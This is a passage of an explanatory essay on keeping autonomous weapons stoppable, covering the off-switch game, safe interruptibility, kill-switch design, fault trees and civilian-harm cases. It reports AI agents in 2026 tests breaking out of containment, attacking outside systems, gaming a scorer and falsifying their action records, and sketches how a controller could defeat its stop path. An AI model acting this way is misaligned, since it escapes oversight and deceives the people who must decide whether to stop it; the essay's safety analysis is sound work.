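- **Deferring** to a perfectly informed person is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The machine therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. The person's decision gives it information it lacks, so it does not need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

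This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

**10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e**

Here *p* is the probability, according to the machine, that the action is good. With *p* at 0.8, this comes to 8 − 12*e*. Deferring is then better than acting only if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. The more certain the machine is, the fewer mistakes it can accept:

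| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfectly informed person | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | About 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If a machine's calculations leave no doubt about the best action, checking with a person can't improve the expected result, and makes it worse if the person ever makes a mistake. This is a serious problem for weapons, because operators do make mistakes. In the simulated drone strikes that Holbrook and colleagues studied, participants got about 30% of their first answers wrong. If a machine calculated a 95% chance that its target was correct, its calculations would favor bypassing such an operator. That 95% estimate could also be wrong, since neural networks can assign high probabilities to incorrect classifications.

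A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. In their model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have, and found that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the game when the players cannot observe everything, so the person may lack information that the machine has.

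The machine must also treat being stopped as evidence that its action was a bad idea. If it treats the switch as random, waiting is never better than both acting and switching itself off. In the example, a switch that stopped the machine at random half the time would reduce the expected value of its action from 4 to 2.

Hamilton's imaginary drone meets neither condition. Its score counts every launcher as worth 10 points, so it has no uncertainty about its goal, and the operator's "no" only lowers its score. Developers could try to build in the uncertainty the game requires, but the game does not include a method for training a neural network to have it. The result is a good guide to what designers should aim for, but weak grounds for giving the machine access to its own off switch.

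Even a machine that starts with no knowledge of its switch may learn to avoid interruptions, for instance by disabling the switch, if they reduce its reward during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a safely interruptible agent as one that does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. It proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property, and that another method, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Q-learning rates each step by the best action that could follow it, while Sarsa rates it by the action that did follow. Suppose that flying into a valley leads to an attack worth 10 points, but the operator interrupts half the time. Sarsa would rate the valley at about 5 and might choose a route worth 7 where the operator's signal doesn't reach. Q-learning would still rate the valley at 10, so the interruptions would not teach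 it to avoid the signal. The proof covers only what a system learns from being interrupted. An AI could still read about its switch in a manual and work out that disabling it would help.

### Target recognisers and planning agents

Most of the AI in today's munitions could not act on its own safeguards. A narrow targeting network receives an image and produces a position and a label with a probability, such as "tank, 94%". It may mistake a tractor for a tank, but it cannot represent the kill switch or take any action that would affect it.

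A flight controller that learns by trial and error has more scope to act on its safeguards, because it can learn from the consequences of its actions. If aborted flights earn no points and hills block the abort signal, it may learn to fly behind hills, even with no representation of radio or of an operator. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who wrote about the Patriot shootdowns, told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in such systems usually comes from following instructions too literally or exploiting a flaw in the reward, and rarely involves higher-level understanding. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

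A general agent, such as a large language model with access to software tools, can read documents, make multi-step plans, and write and run programs. Its training text includes descriptions of kill switches and of how computers work, so it can represent its own shutdown even if nobody has mentioned shutdown to it.

General agents have also begun to operate physical machines. Anthropic is testing a standard that lets them control laboratory and factory equipment, such as microscopes and robotic arms. Each device comes with a file that lists what the device can measure and adjust, and which safety limits apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude still needs expert oversight because its physical reasoning is limited. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech, for example, had to help it recognise that foam in their samples was a physical problem and not a software bug.

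This equipment is not military, but an army could connect a general agent to drones in a similar way. It could also use one to plan missions while narrow networks on the drones recognise targets. The agent would usually need to know the drones' limits to plan within them, but the danger would come from letting it change the software that enforces those limits.

### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

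General agents have already worked around controls their developers relied on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on computer-security tasks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running these models set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

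Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

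Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for any safeguard in which a person uses a system's own reports to decide whether to stop it. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join it.

OpenAI had not applied all its usual safeguards to these tests. It says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from a test done after the break-in, when OpenAI knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not set out to confirm OpenAI's claims, and METR had to rely on AI tools that were often unreliable to analyse the enormous volume of records.

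Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of the runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, and Anthropic saw no sign that they were pursuing a goal of their own.

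When the three models encountered evidence that their targets were real, the oldest recognised this and continued, another suspected it but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although the open connection supports it.

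None of these agents controlled a weapon, and they reportedly acted to complete a test, not to avoid being switched off. Their tasks involved breaking into computers, so the companies were partly measuring skill at getting past controls. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate should not be applied to weapons because it depends on the tasks and on how many runs had an open connection. The incidents are no evidence that an image recogniser in a munition would attack its operator.

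They are strong evidence that a general agent with an ordinary assigned task can get past controls its developers thought adequate, without any person directing it to. The Claude incidents raise another danger, which doesn't involve resisting control. Developers train and test weapons largely in simulation, and an agent that mistook a real mission for an exercise might attack real people, believing they were simulated.

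### Putting the stop out of reach

An AI can defeat its own kill switch only if it has both a reason and a means. Work on the off-switch game and safe interruptibility addresses the reason, but nobody can yet verify by inspection what a large trained model will aim for in a new situation. Engineers can check the means much more easily, because they consist of wires, radio signals and permissions to change software. The controller must therefore be unable to sense or change the stop path, its power supply or its software.

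The rule applies to every part of the path between the operator and the weapon:

| Part of the stop path | How a controller might defeat it | Design that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Power | It drains or switches off a shared battery. | The stop unit has its own battery, and the weapon locks if that battery runs down. |
| Software | It changes the stop unit's program. | No connection lets the controller write to the stop unit. |
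| Radio link | It flies behind a hill that blocks the signal. | The weapon locks when the heartbeat stops. |
| Heartbeat | It generates the signal itself. | The stop unit accepts only signed heartbeats, and the signing key stays on the ground. |
| Weapon lock | It fires the weapon by another route. | Every firing signal has to pass through the lock. |
| Operator's picture | It reports a false position or hides a problem. | A separate tracker or camera reports to the operator. |

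The US Army's drone kill switch has power and software separate from the drone's controller, but a drone that flew out of the switch's range would keep going. Runtime monitors also need to be separate from the controller, with a source of position data that the controller cannot alter.

A controller that can tell when its kill switch is out of action could behave well only while the switch works, so designers have reason to keep it from sensing the stop path as well as from changing it. Preventing sensing is harder, because an ordinary autopilot needs to detect a lost link in order to fly home. Designers can give that job to the stop unit, which would lock the weapon before ordering the drone to return. By the time the controller could infer that the link had failed, it would no longer be able to attack. A general agent may still work out from a map that a hill will block the signal, so the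 lock has to hold even when the controller knows exactly how the lock works.

Engineers can test this without knowing what the AI will do. They can replace the controller with a hostile program that has the same connections and is written to keep the weapon active by every available means. Fuze engineers make a similar assumption when they set the probability of a software error to 100%. If the hostile program cannot defeat the stop, the developer has much better evidence that the stop works than any number of flights in which the real controller behaved well could provide. The test is only as good as the hostile program, so a team that did not design the stop should write that program.

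A separate stop path adds weight and cost. It also makes stopping cruder, because it cannot rely on the controller to choose a safe landing place, so the drone needs a second, simpler autopilot or has to crash. Errors in the stop unit also take longer to correct if nobody can change it by radio, because technicians have to connect a cable to every munition. This could take weeks for a stock of 10,000.

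The rule is easier to follow in a munition than in a data centre, where an agent and the software that restrains it may run on the same machines. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working towards automatic shutdown. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 54 kilometres in that time. An army that lets a general-purpose agent direct drones from a data centre therefore needs a stop unit on each drone, and must control those units from a station the agent cannot access.

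## How far the layers together protect non-combatants

A stop unit that the controller cannot alter is one of several layers of protection. If a munition's AI picks the wrong target, the attack goes ahead only if the boundary check, the runtime monitor and the operator all fail to stop it. Each of these layers stops some of the errors that reach it, but a fault tree shows how much their combined protection of non-combatants depends on the layers failing independently.

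### A fault tree with numbers

The figures here are illustrative and describe no real weapon. The top event is "the munition attacks the wrong target", and an AND gate below it joins the AI's error to the failure of each layer. Over 10,000 sorties:

1. **The AI** picks a wrong target once in 100 sorties, which makes 100 errors.
2. **The boundary check** stops 90% of them, because most of the wrong targets lie outside the permitted area. Ten remain.
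3. **The runtime monitor**, which blocks attacks near the schools, hospitals and homes on its map, stops 80% of those. Two remain.
4. **The operator** aborts half of what is left, so the munitions make one wrong attack in 10,000 sorties.

But the boundary check and the monitor use the same map. Suppose an error in the map defeats both in 5% of cases. Five of the 100 errors then pass through, and the checks reduce the other 95 to 1.9. The operator faces 6.9 wrong attacks instead of two and stops half, which leaves about 3.5. If jamming also blocks the operator half the time, the operator stops only a quarter of the 6.9, and about 5.2 remain.

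The table shows how this result changes with other assumptions:

| Assumption | Wrong attacks in 10,000 sorties |
|---|---|
| All the layers fail independently | 1 |
| A bad map defeats both automatic checks in 5% of cases | 3.5 |
| Jamming also blocks the operator half the time | 5.2 |
| The same, but the monitor is perfect whenever the map is right | 3.8 |
| The same as the 5.2 case, but the map is bad in only 2.5% of cases | 3.3 |
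| The same as the 5.2 case, but the boundary check stops only 10% of errors | 17 |

Halving the number of map errors helps more than perfecting the monitor, because the shared cause accounts for most of the risk, as in the beta-factor model. The last row could describe fighting in a town, where most of the civilians the AI might mistake for targets are inside the permitted area. The same munition, with the same safeguards, would then make more than three times as many wrong attacks.

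A rate of 5.2 in 10,000 is about one wrong attack in 1,900 sorties. An army that flew 100 sorties would have about a 5% chance of making at least one wrong attack. Over 10,000 sorties, the chance would exceed 99%.

### Which layers act on which route

The tree covers only errors that begin with the AI's choice of target. The six routes to harm meet different layers:

| Route to harm | Layers that act on it | What can still get through |
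|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Tests, target-type limits, different kinds of sensor, an operator with time to abort | A civilian who resembles the target to every sensor |
| Boundary breach | Boundary lock with two sources of position, mission clock, runtime monitor | An attack inside a boundary that someone drew in the wrong place |
| Lost link | Heartbeat, rules on when permission to attack returns | An attack by a weapon whose designers let it finish alone |
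| Hijacking and deception | Authenticated commands, checks between sensors, boundary lock | Commands from a captured control centre, or a decoy that fools every sensor |
| Development tampering | Separated duties, signatures, independent audit, boundary lock | A backdoor with an untested trigger, inside the permitted area |
| Unintended learned behaviour | Careful rewards, tests, interlocks and a stop path the AI cannot alter | Harmful behaviour that breaks none of the limits |

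The protection is strongest against boundary breaches and lost links, and weaker against misidentification.

Locks outside the AI are useful even when the AI has acquired a hostile aim. If a munition contains a backdoor but its firing circuit works only inside one uninhabited valley, it cannot attack a town, although the lock does not protect a family that happens to be in the valley. Such locks are the best reason to think that a well-designed weapon is unlikely to carry out widespread attacks.

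### Attacks that pass every layer

Suppose a commander activates a munition against pickup trucks carrying armed men, and a farmer drives into the permitted area with irrigation pipes and three relatives in the back of his truck. The boundary lock measures position correctly, the monitor detects no school nearby, and the sensors all detect a pickup carrying people and long metal objects, as they would with the intended target. An operator might notice that the objects are pipes, or might mistake them for weapons because the target description led him to expect weapons.

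American drone operators made a similar error on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul. They were looking for a white Toyota Corolla they believed would carry a bomb. They followed one for about eight hours, then killed its driver, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon later admitted that all ten were civilians. The Air Force reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The operators had far more time than a munition's final dive allows, so more time to look does not always correct a person's mistaken belief about the target.

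A mistaken order also passes every layer, because the layers enforce the order. If one order in 1,000 names a civilian building by mistake and nothing checks it, that adds ten wrong attacks in 10,000 sorties, none of which a better target recogniser would prevent. An OR gate at the top of the fault tree combines these ten with the 5.2 wrong attacks that begin with the AI.

The safeguards can make an unlawful order more effective. A commander who wants to destroy a village can draw the permitted area around it, and the boundary lock then keeps every munition over the village. Requiring signed commands doesn't prevent this, because a signature proves that the order came from the commander without showing whether it is lawful.

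Some weapons have no such layers. The Pentagon's directive doesn't bind other armies, and a group that builds attack drones from hobby parts can leave out the boundary lock and authenticated abort. Suppose one munition in five lacks all three layers in the fault tree. Those munitions would make 100 wrong attacks in 10,000 sorties, compared with 5.2 for the rest, so the average would rise to about 24. Fitting ordinary safeguards to the unprotected fifth would save many more people than improving the safeguards on the others.

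### The school in Minab

American forces harmed non-combatants in an ordinary attack on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The missiles were not acting as autonomous weapons, because people had chosen the target in advance.

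A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That finding rules out a missile that was aimed at the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and missed. The school had operated since 2016, was separated from the compound by a wall, and had signs, a playground and children's murals. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that, according to the mission, American forces had neither updated their targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was military. The mission, which is not a court, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

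The Pentagon has not released its own investigation. In October, officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was still under way. Accounts of its contents therefore rest on anonymous officials. They describe several missed chances to prevent the strike:

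- **A note in the wrong system.** An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
- **Little time.** American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff did in minutes some of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* describes.
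- **No civilian-protection review.** Nobody from the teams that map civilians around a target reviewed the site. The Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, as Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, recounts.

AI's role is less certain. Planners used Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, to combine radar, satellite and other data and suggest how to attack each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials told reporters that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In March, sources quoted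 in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. According to that article, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military had already identified.

These accounts may be compatible, since people could have left the record out of date and then relied on software to detect the error. But the reports of over-reliance trace largely to the same anonymous officials, so agreement among the reports is weak confirmation. The published findings support two causes, an outdated record and a failure to verify it. They do not establish that AI contributed, and the available reporting does not show that an AI chose the school.

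A kill switch or a heartbeat would not have stopped the strike, because nobody with the power to stop it appears to have known that anything was wrong. A boundary drawn from the same database would have treated the school as part of the military site. A check against independent information might have prevented the strike. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told reporters that it had already found some anomalies. The numbers of anomalies and false alarms are not public.

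### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected more layers to solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily follow. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene.

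His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where small faults together misled the operators about the state of the reactor. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, although it showed only that the system had sent the command to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

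Perrow also argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers had added metal plates as a precaution against a meltdown. In 1966, a piece of one plate broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

An autonomous weapon with many safeguards fits his description fairly well. Its layers interact. For example, an American officer made a Patriot battery's launchers ready without realising that the battery was still in automatic mode. The final seconds of an attack also leave little time to work out what is happening. When two armies' autonomous weapons meet, they form a combined system that neither army designed or can test in peacetime.

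The theory is hard to disprove, though, because if a complex system has no accident for 30 years, a supporter can answer that it will have one eventually. Calling accidents inevitable also doesn't specify how often they happen, and a weapon that fails once a century is very different from one that fails every month.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. They found that crews train constantly, several people watch the same operation, and even junior sailors can stop a landing if they notice a danger. Crews also learn from errors because people report them. On one carrier, a sailor admitted losing a tool on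 the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

The U.S. Navy's submarine record is stronger evidence because it covers decades. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof for every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine surface. The Navy has since lost one submarine at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not fully SUBSAFE-certified.

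The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the high-reliability school, but he found many near-accidents, some of them caused by safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm at several bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the order to take off instead of the sabotage alarm. Pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

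No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, so both schools can cite the history in their favour. The submarine record shows that a determined organisation can make a complex machine very safe. But autonomous weapons face an enemy who changes methods to defeat a better sensor, while water pressure stays the same however good the hull is. High reliability also depends on prompt news of errors and on people with time to act on it. An army may never learn whom a munition killed, and nobody can stop a munition in its final dive the way a sailor can stop a carrier landing. The strengths of these organisations are easier to reproduce in the offices that check targets and software than in the weapon itself.

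### Errors that repeat until someone stops them

Paul Scharre takes up Perrow's argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), but he is concerned with the size of an accident as well as its likelihood. A soldier who makes a mistake may notice it and hold fire the next time. An autonomous weapon with a faulty rule can repeat the error until someone intervenes or it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may be doing the same. The number of wrong attacks is roughly:

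**wrong attacks = r × t, up to the number of munitions available**

- *r* is the number of wrong attacks per hour.
- *t* is the number of hours until someone discovers the error and stops the weapons.

Suppose an army has 200 munitions that together attack 20 vehicles an hour, and all of them misclassify a new model of tractor as a tank. If these tractors are the only vehicles in the area and the army takes three hours to discover the error, it will have destroyed 60 tractors.

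If a person must approve each attack and recognises a tractor half the time, the chance of mistakenly approving five in a row is about 3%, assuming each judgement is independent. But an operator who has learned to trust the software could approve all 60. A counter that locked the weapons after every five attacks until someone had reviewed the results would be more dependable. The army would then destroy five tractors before the first review. The lock would also interrupt a successful defence against a large attack.

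Scharre's best evidence comes from finance. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital made more than 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $440 million. Staff had installed new code correctly on seven servers but missed an eighth, where an obsolete function became active. They were present throughout, but they misunderstood the fault and, while trying to fix it, removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

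There is no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon repeating an error on this scale. Munitions are also slower than trades, and each one can attack only once. The argument applies most directly to weapons that fire many times, such as air-defence guns, and to large groups of munitions that their operator cannot reach.

### Could machines spare more civilians?

People also kill civilians, so a fair test compares an autonomous weapon with soldiers under the same conditions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot feels no anger or fear and does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence even if it is destroyed while waiting. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could not wait,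 because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

Arkin cited a U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Human misconduct is therefore common enough to be worth reducing, but the survey is not evidence that a machine would do better, because many civilians die through mistaken identity, which a machine's calm does not prevent.

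People identified objects more accurately than software, at least in older tests. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 report that Air Force Times cites. Image recognition has probably improved since then. The figures also don't distinguish between missing a tank, which may be harmless to civilians, and labelling a tractor as a tank. In the same article, Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

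A more accurate weapon could harm more people if armies used it more. If a new system halves the number of wrong attacks per 100 but lets an army make three times as many attacks, the total number of wrong attacks rises by 50%. An army might instead use the greater accuracy to make fewer, better-chosen attacks. Commanders decide which to do, and the pace of attacks on the first day in Iran suggests that they may choose to attack more.

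Machines have a clearer advantage when they can only block an attack, never start one. An automatic check that compares each target with recent images could catch bad records that tired staff miss, and its own errors would block some lawful attacks but would not directly kill a civilian. The benefit depends on whether the staff keep checking too. Suppose the staff alone catch 50 of every 100 bad records. If software catches 40 of the 100 and the staff still catch half of the rest, 30 get through. But if the staff come to rely on the software and catch only 10% of the remaining 60, then 54 get through, more than the 50 that get through without it.
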